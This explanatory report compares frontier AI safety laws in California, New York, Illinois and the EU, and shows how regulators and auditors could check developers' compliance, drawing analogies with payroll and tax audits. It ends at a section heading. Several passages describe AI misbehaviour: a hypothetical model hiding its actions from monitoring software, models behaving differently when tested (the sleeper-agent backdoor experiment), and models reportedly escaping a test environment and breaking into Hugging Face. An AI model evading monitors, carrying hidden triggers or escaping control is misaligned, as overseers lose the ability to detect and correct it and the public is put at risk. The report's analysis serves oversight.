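# How Regulators Can Check Whether AI Developers Meet Their Legal Safety Duties

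## What AI safety laws require and who may check it

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. These duties concern severe risks, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack on its own, or escaping its operators' control. California was the first American state to enact such a law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York finalized its RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in March 2026, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

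The laws share a basic design. A developer must write a document, called a safety framework, that describes how it assesses and limits severe risks. It must then follow that framework, report on its models, and tell a public authority when something goes badly wrong. Regulators have difficulty checking whether a developer has done all this because most of the evidence is inside the company and outsiders see only parts of it. A cloud provider knows how much computing power the developer rents from it, an outside tester may have the model for a few weeks, and a customer sees only the released product.

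### From training run to release

A frontier model starts as a neural network containing many billions of numbers, called weights, that are initially more or less random. The developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, code and images, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network predicts this data better. Training takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure the effort by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The American laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations (1 followed by 26 zeros).

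After this first run, the network can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they train it on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, they let it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. Tests then measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and someone decides whether to release it. Users usually get access through an app or a programming interface, though some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The company's own staff have often been using the model for some time before its release.

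The legal definitions follow these stages closely. Suppose an invented company, Developer A, uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its first training run and another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Developer A's total therefore exceeds California's threshold of 10²⁶, although neither stage does alone. If Developer A planned the second stage from the start, it was a frontier developer under California law from the first day of training, because the definition covers a company that "intends to use" that much computing power. It would cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ an eighth of the way through its first run.

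A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to outside testers does not count, nor does using it in-house. The hypothetical Developer A could therefore have its own engineers use a new model for half a year before it had to publish a report on that model. California requires less during that period. Large developers must send the state, normally every three months, a summary of "any assessment" they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. This rule does not itself require an assessment, so whether one takes place depends on what the developer has promised in its framework about internal use.

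### Audit, inspection, evaluation

People use these words loosely, and the differences matter for what a regulator can conclude.

An audit is an independent examination of evidence against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Suppose a fictional company, Developer A, requires its head of safety to approve every release. An auditor would examine the records of recent releases, check that each was approved beforehand, and report the result. An inspection is an examination by a public authority with legal powers of access, so the company cannot simply refuse. A safety evaluation tests what the model itself can or will do. Testers might ask it questions about growing a dangerous pathogen and have specialists grade the answers.

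A company can run excellent evaluations and ignore the results. It can also pass an audit even though its model is dangerous, if its written rules were weak.

Distributed monitoring spreads the checking over several parties, each of which sees a different part of the developer's conduct and can report it. None of the four laws uses the term, but all rely on the idea to some degree.

### The four laws side by side

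METR, a nonprofit research group that tests frontier models, compares the laws in an overview last updated in July 2026. The entries below draw on that overview and on two statutes, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The European column also uses the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code is a set of detailed commitments that a developer can sign as one way of complying with the AI Act.

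| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall only on those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations on the EU market; the AI Office can exempt models or add smaller ones |
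| Main duties | Public framework; report with each new model; summaries of internal-use risk every three months | As California, with a more detailed framework; disclosure statement every two years | As California, plus a yearly independent audit and a yearly disclosure statement | Risk assessment and mitigation, evaluations, security; under the Code, also a framework and a model report for the AI Office |
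| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Under the Code: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
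| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | European AI Office |

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three state laws as versions of one core template. All three define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The European Code covers similar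 risks and adds harmful manipulation.

Revenue divides American developers into two tiers. A company above 10²⁶ operations but with less than $500 million in revenue still has to publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only companies above the revenue threshold must also have a framework and follow it. The threshold applies to revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates, so a fast-growing company can change tier on 1 January without changing its models.

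In Europe, how a company shows compliance depends on whether it has signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta declined, and METR notes that companies that have not signed must show compliance by other adequate means. The AI Office can hold signatories to specific written commitments, but for other companies it first has to decide what counts as adequate.

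The deadlines in the table depend on different definitions of an incident. For example, an intruder might copy the weights of the invented Developer A's model without anyone getting hurt. The state laws count unauthorized access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so Developer A would not have to file an incident report for the theft alone. Under the Code, the theft is a serious cybersecurity breach, which Developer A should report to the AI Office within five days.

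In a second hypothetical event at the same company, a model in internal use hides its actions from the software that monitors it, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. All three states require a report, because their lists of reportable incidents include deceptive subversion of a developer's controls even when no harm follows, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The Code's reporting categories are based on harm or a security breach, so it is less clear that this event fits any of them.

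The states also count their deadlines from different events. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident. Illinois's 72 hours run from when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and New York uses that test alongside the developer's own determination. Suppose Developer A's engineers notice a gap in the monitoring logs at noon on Monday, 1 March 2027, and confirm the cause at noon on Friday. If the gap alone justified a reasonable belief, the 72-hour report was due at noon on Thursday, before the investigation had finished. If it did not, Developer A has until noon the following Monday. Anyone checking this deadline has to find out what the engineers knew on the first day, which they cannot tell from the date on the report.

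### How a company's own framework becomes binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The duty to comply is the most important part. Several developers already had such frameworks as voluntary policies, but breaking them had no direct legal consequence. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law and can be fined. The New York and Illinois laws use the same wording.

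The statute lists the subjects a company's framework must cover but lets the company decide what to say about them. The framework must describe, among other things, the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, the response to incidents, and the risks of internal use. The statute does not specify where to set the thresholds. New York requires somewhat more, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.

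There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the related argument that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own risk management and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify their claims.

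Because SB 53 holds each developer to its own published framework, the legal standard differs from company to company, and a developer that writes a careful framework can expose itself to more liability than one that writes a vague one. A developer may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. The text of SB 53 does not forbid changes that weaken the framework. A regulator that suspects a breach therefore has to establish which version was in force on the day in question before it can say what the duty was.

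A large developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This gives a regulator another way to check compliance, by comparing what the company said about its conduct with the records of that conduct.

### The audit Illinois kept and New York dropped

From 1 January 2028, every large developer under the Illinois law must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins, finds no equivalent requirement in California or New York. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, and whether it published the reports that must accompany new models. The audit report must also assess the developer's internal controls,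 meaning its procedures for making sure that required steps happen. METR stresses that the statute does not direct the auditor to judge whether a model is safe.

New York nearly adopted the same rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit among the requirements of the act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. She signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it substantially. The amended text, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the whole article and has no audit clause. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the removal of the audit requirement to months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. Another New York State Senate bill, S. 10373, would give a "third party verifier" access to unredacted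 documents and to everything a developer files with the state.

In Illinois, the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress opposed the audit clause as premature because certified auditors, auditing methods and settled safety standards did not yet exist. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. The NYU Stern Center considers the objection weak, partly because the duty starts only in 2028 and partly because checking whether a company kept its own promises requires no agreement on what makes a model safe. The second reason is stronger. The delay allows time to write standards but does not guarantee that anyone will write them, and the statute requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" in a field that has few of its own. Even so, an auditor can establish whether a promised test took place before a release without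 judging how good the test was.

### Who is in a position to check

Until 2028, no American state law will give regulators an independent auditor's conclusion about a frontier developer. Regulators have other information, most of which comes from the developers. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and may review reports that members of the public submit through the same channel. The California and Illinois laws also protect certain employees who report dangers or violations.

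New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contact persons, and each state will publish a register of those that have filed. Anyone can then ask why a company that plainly trains very large models is missing from it. New York's office can also write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Illinois's statute requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims".

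The European AI Office has the most direct access. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, which includes the office, has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls. According to METR, signatories to the Code should have independent specialists test every new frontier model and retest their most capable models at least every six months, though a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer, does not need a new outside evaluation at release.

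Regulators depend partly on the developer even to determine whether the law covers it, because the developer knows how many operations a training run took. California's legislature evidently recognized this problem, since SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, with the aim of making them verifiable by parties other than the developer.

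### The federal position

The United States has no federal law with comparable duties. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects challengers to argue, among other things, that compulsory frameworks compel speech and that differing state rules burden interstate commerce. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and states continued to enact these laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald.

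In September 2026 the president and six technology companies agreed to a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord covers similar subjects to the Illinois audit clause, but a company that ignores it breaks no law. The FRONTIER Act is a bill and binds nobody unless it passes. In November 2026 Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still described the federal government as grappling with the questions that California had begun to answer.

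California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own. Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of its whole act if that standard requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. The accord seems unlikely to qualify in any of these states because it is voluntary and requires nothing. It might still matter indirectly, since a developer that falsely told the public it had set up the accord's controls could violate the state bans on materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

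## How checking safety duties differs from auditing accounts and payroll

The Illinois legislature told auditors of AI developers to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accountancy. Accountants have had generations to work out how an outsider can check a company's figures. Some of their methods also work for checking safety duties, but others depend on conditions that are mostly missing at an AI developer. A payroll audit is a simple example of where those conditions hold.

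### Checking a month's wages

US federal law requires employers to pay most hourly workers one and a half times their normal rate for every hour beyond 40 in a week. Suppose an invented company, Developer A, employs a data-centre technician at $30 an hour, and her time sheets for four weeks show 40, 46, 40 and 44 hours. Developer A owes her $4,800 for 160 ordinary hours (160 × $30) and $450 for 10 hours of overtime (10 × $45), or $5,250 before deductions. If it paid her $5,100, it counted all 170 hours at the ordinary rate.

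An auditor can check the technician's $5,250 in wages against several other records. Her payslip should start from that sum and list the deductions. The bank's records should show that the rest reached her account. The wages that Developer A reported to the tax authority should include the full amount. The technician can also confirm or dispute the hours.

If a supervisor deletes the six extra hours from the second week before the payroll office sees them, the expected sum falls to $4,980. The payslip, the bank transfer and the tax filing will agree with each other but all be wrong, because they derive from the same false time sheet. Only the technician's account, or a separate record such as the building's door-badge log, can reveal the missing $270.

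Government investigators work in much the same way. They examine a company's records to determine which laws and exemptions apply, review payroll and time records, and question employees, according to the US Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #44*. They often spot-check records and privately interview certain employees to confirm them, according to *enforcement remedies penalties and settlements*, a guide from MTAS, a University of Tennessee service for local governments. The Labor Department rarely opens a case on its own initiative, and most cases begin when an employee or a competitor complains, according to the National Law Review.

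Payroll auditing works because a fixed rule gives one right answer and the company applies that rule to thousands of similar payments. It also works because people outside the payroll office hold matching records, and one of them loses money when a payment is wrong.

### Evidence from tax returns

Tax research gives some idea of how much those outside records matter. Employers, banks and other third parties report some kinds of income directly to the tax authority. For others, such as a small business's takings, the authority may have only what the taxpayer reports.

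*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed a field experiment in Denmark with a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. Officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The random choice is important because tax offices normally pick returns that look suspicious, so their usual results are a poor guide to how much other people evade. The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties reported, but substantial evasion on income that people reported themselves.

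The following year, officials sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties reported, because there was hardly any evasion on that income to deter.

The American figures show a similar gap. Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that people report wages with 99 percent accuracy but misreport about 55 percent of income subject to little or no third-party reporting, including some business, farm and rental income.

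Third-party reporting alone cannot explain the whole gap in compliance. American employers also withhold tax from wages before paying them, and the IRS (2024), the US tax agency, finds that compliance is higher with third-party reporting and higher still with withholding. People were not randomly assigned to earn one kind of income or the other, so landlords may differ from employees in ways other than how their income is reported. The IRS projected its 2022 figures largely from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016. It planned an update for autumn 2025, which had still not appeared on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

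Matching records does not end cheating either. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, estimates that the federal government loses between $116 billion and $304 billion a year to tax fraud. Part of that estimate comes from a simulation of the shadow economy, where people deliberately leave no records to match.

Despite these limits, the Danish and American results both give AI regulators reason for concern. A developer's quarterly risk summary or incident report resembles self-reported income, because the state usually has nothing to compare it with. Nobody has measured developers' compliance, so the 55 percent misreporting figure can't be assumed to apply to them. But a regulator who relies on such filings is using the kind of evidence that has proved least reliable in taxation. The Danish letters suggest that the prospect of an audit also improves this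 kind of reporting the most.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Some safety duties are as easy to check as wages. For example, anyone can look up whether a developer published a report with its new model. It is harder to check duties that concern what happened inside the company or how dangerous a model is.

Safety has no agreed measure equivalent to the $5,250. If Developer A's model correctly answers 62 percent of a set of questions about dangerous pathogens, an auditor has no rule for calculating whether that is too many. The only limit to compare it with may be one that Developer A chose. Financial auditors can use accounting standards issued by recognised bodies. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) doubt that a fixed standard would work for AI, because standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. They consider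 the way standards are now produced harmful because it yields many inconsistent documents that developers ignore, and they want a permanent board to keep revising the methods.

That argument is convincing for tests of what a model can do, but much weaker for procedural duties, because whether a test came before a release does not go out of date. Manheim and colleagues also suggest that developers predict a model's abilities before training, then compare the predictions with the results. This would give an auditor something like an expected sum. A wrong prediction would be a reason to look closer, but would not by itself prove a breach.

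Payroll auditors also benefit from repetition. A company with 500 employees and 26 paydays a year makes 13,000 payments, nearly all by the same procedure, so an auditor who checks a random sample learns something about the rest. Developer A might release four models in a year. Each could involve a different team, different tests and a different argument for why the release was acceptable, so an auditor who finds that three were handled properly learns little about the fourth. But an auditor can examine all four releases, which would be impractical with 13,000 payments.

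An underpaid worker notices on payday, but if Developer A skips a test for biological risk, probably nothing visible happens, either because the model was harmless or because nobody tried to misuse it. The harms that the state laws define as catastrophic are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence of compliance. Unlike underpaid workers, the people put at risk have no way of knowing about the skipped test, so complaints have to come from staff, who may be risking their jobs. Self-interest leads underpaid workers to complain, but AI regulators have to rely partly on the California and Illinois protections for employees who report dangers.

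Even an alert regulator may find only the developer's own records. Developer A's engineers run the tests on the company's own computers, store the results there and write the report. The company's bank has its own record of payments but no copy of the test results. Most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Where developers allow deeper access, they can substantially influence what the assessors examine, when they examine it and what they publish. An auditor needs an independent source, meaning evidence that the developer did not produce and cannot alter. A few exist, such as a cloud provider's usage records or an outside tester's own notes.

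A developer can also retrain its model, give it new tools or loosen its safeguards while the auditor is still writing, whereas the wages for March 2027 stay the same however long the audit takes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change.

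The danger can change even when the model stays the same. When OpenAI released GPT-3.5, people assumed that a model that only produced text could not carry out projects with many steps. In early 2023, outside programmers built AutoGPT, a program that linked several copies of a language model together to carry out such projects. Manheim and colleagues point out that no internal audit had tested for this. An auditor could have described the model accurately and still missed this use.

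Secrecy is a more familiar obstacle. Payslips contain some private facts but nothing that could ruin the company, whereas a model's weights are worth stealing and the questions in a biological test may themselves be hazardous. Brundage and colleagues accept that much of this information is legitimately confidential, but note that companies routinely show sensitive material under controlled terms to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. Developer A could, for example, let two members of an audit team read certain documents on its premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

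Secrecy is a poor reason to refuse an auditor access to approval records, though it is a better reason to keep copies of the model weights on the developer's premises. Secrecy also has a lasting drawback, because the public usually sees only a summary and has to trust the people who saw the rest.

The last difference is that an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a payslip stays the same whether or not an auditor is reading it. The same problem has arisen in car testing, where Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect a laboratory emissions test and lower emissions during it.

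With AI models, such behaviour could arise without anyone intending it. Manheim and colleagues mention "sleeper agents" as a new threat. The name comes from a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. A tester who used only the 2023 instructions would have found nothing wrong. The researchers built in this behaviour on purpose, so the experiment shows that it is possible but not how common it is in released models. The result is still a good reason to examine how a developer trained a model as well as how the model performs. Manheim and colleagues compare this to medicines and nuclear power, where nobody can tell from the finished product alone whether it is safe.

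### What auditors can carry over

Financial auditors recalculate only some of the figures in a company's accounts, and they also test its internal controls. If Developer A's payroll software is supposed to block any payment that lacks a second approval, an auditor can look for payments that went out without one and watch what happens when someone submits such a payment on a test system.

The same method suits a safety duty. Developer A's software might be set up to block the publication of a model until the biological test results are on file and the head of safety has signed. Besides checking past approvals, an auditor can ask an engineer to try publishing a harmless dummy model without the signature. If the dummy goes through, the control does not work, however good the written policy is. If the software blocks it, the auditor still has to find out who can switch the block off, because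 a control that the chief executive can override gives limited assurance.

Auditors of accounts also keep working papers, a file of what they examined, where it came from and how they reached their conclusion. Another auditor should be able to follow the file and see whether the conclusion holds. Working papers are arguably more important in AI than in accounting, because the public cannot see the evidence and a regulator with access to the file may be the only one who can catch a careless audit. Since models change quickly, the auditor also has to record exactly which version they examined.

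A third practice is to state how much confidence a conclusion deserves. In accounting, a full audit gives "reasonable assurance" and a lighter review gives "limited assurance", so readers know the two involve different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four such levels for AI audits. The highest would rule out significant deception by the company, but they consider the top two not yet feasible.

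Like auditors, regulators can also compare separate records, provided the records are independent. If Developer A reports that it spent three days testing a model on 64 chips, the system that assigns chips to jobs should show 64 chips × 72 hours = 4,608 chip-hours of use. If that entry is missing, the developer would need to explain why. A matching entry is weaker evidence if the same engineer can edit both records, and stronger evidence if a cloud provider kept one of them.

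An auditor who wants evidence from a bank has to get it directly from the bank, as the Wirecard case showed. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after conceding that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. Two banks in the Philippines, which supposedly held the money, said that documents bearing their names were false. Forged papers had taken the place of evidence from these independent sources. An AI auditor should likewise ask the outside testing firm for its report and not accept the developer's copy.

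### Two claims side by side

The table compares two claims Developer A might make: "overtime was paid in March" and "the released model was tested for biological risk before release".

| | Overtime in March | Biological test before release |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor settles first | Which employees the overtime rule covers | Which version users received, what counts as a test, and which date counts as the release |
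| Expected result | $5,250 for the technician, before deductions | No figure in the state laws; perhaps a named test and a limit in the developer's own framework |
| Records inside the company | Time sheets and payslips | Test logs, results and the release approval |
| Records outside it | Bank transfer, tax filing, the technician's own notes | An outside tester's report, if there was one; a cloud provider's usage records |
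| Who would notice a breach | The technician, on payday | Staff who know that the test did not happen |
| Checking again later | Anyone can redo the sum | Possible only if the developer kept the exact version |
| What a clean result establishes | The technician received her overtime | A particular test took place on a particular version before a particular date |

The second claim can mislead even when every record is genuine. Suppose Developer A runs its biological test from 5 to 7 April 2027 on a checkpoint, a copy of a model saved at one point in its training. The results are within its limit, and the head of safety signs off. Engineers then give the model another week of reinforcement learning to improve its laboratory planning, and the company releases the updated model on 20 April. The logs and signature are genuine and the dates are in the right order, but nobody has tested the model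 that users receive.

An auditor who compared only dates would pass this release, but one who compared the files would find that the tested checkpoint and the released model have different digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change if the file does. It would still be unclear whether Developer A had broken the law, because its framework may allow it to rely on tests of an earlier, similar version. If the framework's only commitment is that "models undergo biological testing before release", the auditor cannot tell which of the two models that commitment covers.

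## Turning a legal duty into claims that can be checked

With more exact wording, the auditor would have known which model to examine. Suppose Developer A replaced that line in its framework with: "Before releasing any new model, we test whether it can help with biological weapons. We test the version we plan to release, with its refusals removed. If it scores above 20%, we hold the release."

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around that training, so testers want to know what a model could do without it. Developer A would therefore test a copy that it has retrained to answer everything.

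This wording is unusually precise, but it contains several promises. Developer A could keep some and break others, so each one needs a separate check.

### From one duty to six claims

The checker begins by copying out the duty exactly. State law obliges Developer A to "comply with" its framework, and the three sentences above define what that involves, provided they were in force on the release date. The checker then splits the text into statements of fact, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. For each statement, they write down what evidence would settle it, who holds that evidence, what test to apply and what result would show a breach. They should do this before opening any files, because someone who has already seen the records can easily convince themselves that the records Developer A kept are the ones it needed to keep.

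Here is the checklist for Developer A:

| Claim | Evidence | Who holds it | Test | Result that shows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A tested every new model | List of releases; list of tests | The public and customers (releases); Developer A (tests) | Start from each release and look for its test | A release without a test |
| The tested copy came from the released version | Digital fingerprints; training records | Developer A; a cloud provider, if it stores the files | Trace the copy back to the file it came from | The copy came from a different version |
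| The copy no longer refused | The copy's answers during the test | Developer A; any outside tester | Count the refusals | More refusals than an agreed limit |
| The test measured help with biological weapons | Questions and grading instructions | Developer A; the specialists who wrote them | Have a biologist read them | Questions about something else, such as school biology |
| The result came before the release | Test log; release approval; public release date | Developer A; any outside tester; the public | Compare the times | A result later than the first customer's access |
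| The score was 20% or lower, or Developer A held the release | Graded answers; release date | Developer A; the graders | Recalculate the score | A score above 20% and a release anyway |

The checker has to start from the releases to find an untested model. If Developer A released four models in a year and tested three, a checker who starts from the test reports will find three matching releases and miss the fourth.

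Retraining a model to stop refusing changes its weights, so the tested copy and the released model will have different fingerprints even if Developer A did everything right. The company therefore has to record the fingerprint of the original file it copied. If that fingerprint matches the released file's and the record is genuine, the claim holds.

The refusals can change the outcome. Suppose the copy answers 30 of the test's 200 questions correctly, a score of 15%, and the log shows that it refused 60. It then answered 30 of the 140 questions it attempted correctly, or 21.4%. Nobody can tell how it would have done on the other 60, which may have been harder or easier, but 15% is not a score "with its refusals removed".

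Developer A also didn't specify which score counts. If it runs the test three times and the copy gets 36, 38 and 44 answers right, the scores are 18%, 19% and 22%. The average, 19.7%, would allow the release, but the highest score would require a hold. The company also didn't specify what ends a hold, so holding the model for one afternoon would satisfy the rule as written. The best time to find such gaps is before the test, when Developer A doesn't yet know which interpretation would suit it.

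Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose requirements for automated compliance tools that also suit human checkers. The evidence should be current, cover everything relevant to the rule, and be verifiable if it comes from an untrusted source. They warn that a checker with incomplete information may pass a system that breaks the rules. They also want each finding to identify the provision and the item at fault, because "non-compliant" alone doesn't show what to fix. In Developer A's case, a useful finding would be that the released model had a week more training than the tested copy, contrary to the framework's second sentence.

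If evidence is missing, such as a test log that Developer A has lost, the checker should record the claim as unproven. Losing the log is itself a breach only if the company also had a duty to keep it.

### Following the rules and being safe

A checker could confirm all six claims without learning whether the test was any good. The questions may have been too easy to reveal anything, the graders may have been careless, or the retraining might have damaged the model's knowledge of biology along with its refusals. Only a specialist can judge whether the test had such flaws. Even if the test was competent, a result of 17% wouldn't establish whether the model is safe enough to release, because Developer A chose the 20% limit itself.

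Procedural compliance means that a company took the required steps, while substantive compliance means that the result is safe enough. The competence of the work falls somewhere between the two. The yearly audit in Illinois is mainly procedural. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks and describes any "material deviations". The act's definitions cover neither phrase, so an auditor who finds that one of four releases was untested will have to decide whether that is material.

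The law firm Cooley expects AI audits to go further, with auditors judging model safety and the effectiveness of safeguards. METR's narrower reading fits the statute better, but the wording of a developer's promises can widen its audit. If Developer A promised that "qualified biologists grade the answers", the auditor would have to check the graders' qualifications. If it promised "effective safeguards", the auditor could hardly avoid assessing whether they work.

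A good argument for keeping the audit narrow is that auditors asked whether a model is safe would have to supply their own standard, and two competent firms could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that experts generally agree safety benchmarks remain contested. California's legislators once considered a similar limit. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols, after giving the young auditing industry time to grow.

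But a company can comply fully with a weak framework. If Developer A raises its limit from 20% to 60% and publishes a justification, its next model can score 55% and still pass the audit. Gallagher makes this objection on behalf of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises. She argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that auditing alone solves little if the standards are weak.

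*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the policy group ARI, separates two kinds of checks. "Compliance assurance" means checking whether a developer follows its framework, and accredited private firms might eventually do some of it. "Adequacy assurance" means checking whether the framework meets minimum federal standards, and ARI would never let the government delegate that judgment. This division seems right, because an auditor whom the developer hires and pays is a poor choice to decide how much risk the public should bear. Somebody has to decide it, though, and ARI notes that current state laws do not guarantee that a framework is adequate.

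### Wording that leaves nothing to test

Several developers have published commitments like this one, quoted by the NYU Stern Center: "we may also solicit external expert input". A company keeps this commitment whether or not it asks experts, so no record could show a breach.

The phrase "as appropriate" causes a similar problem, and legislators use it too. In Illinois, a large developer must review its framework and, "as appropriate", update it at least once a year. An auditor can establish whether the review took place, but can't fault a missing update unless the developer has defined when one would be appropriate. The European Code is also vague about testing models without refusals. As METR summarises it, evaluators should have adequate access to a model "as appropriate", and this "may include" a version with minimal safeguards if one exists and security allows. A signatory could therefore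 decline to provide such a version and still argue that it had complied.

Adjectives can be just as hard to test. Google's framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", Gallagher reports. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Most people would call that increase material, but Google had not set a figure for what counts as material. Google first said that the existing evaluations applied, and later said it had run more.

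Disputes can arise when a company explains the wording of its framework late, as happened with OpenAI. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and wrote in its safety report that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had breached SB 53, because it did not appear to have put in place the safeguards it had promised against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work.

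*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied any breach. The company called its wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods, as it had explained in the safety report that accompanied the release. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on proxy tests. Other critics found the original wording clear. A regulator would have to settle what the promise meant before checking whether OpenAI had kept it.

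A longer definition doesn't necessarily help. OpenAI has also promised to "halt further development" of any model that reaches its "Critical" level until it has specified suitable safeguards. In July 2026 its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several experts thought this met the definition of "Critical" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, agreed that it did on a plain reading. But he noted that the definition refers to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack qualified.

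A breach is easier to spot when a rule sets a numerical limit. In August 2025 xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, Gallagher reports. xAI justified the release by saying the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The score was clearly above the limit, but the parties could still argue about which models the rule covered.

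### What a regulator can do about it

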